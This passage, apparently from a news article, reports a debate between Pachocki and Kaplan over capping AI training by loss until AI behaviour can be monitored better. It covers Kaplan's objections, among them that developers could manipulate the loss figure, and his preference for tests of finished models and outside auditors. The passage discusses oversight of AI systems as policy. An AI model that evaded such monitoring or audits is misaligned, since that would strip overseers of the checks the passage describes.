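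Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also falls over time. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he opposes basing such a limit on loss alone. He notes that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. A limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which raises ability without changing the loss, and it would give them a reason to manipulate the loss figure. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with other checks, including outside auditors inside the companies.
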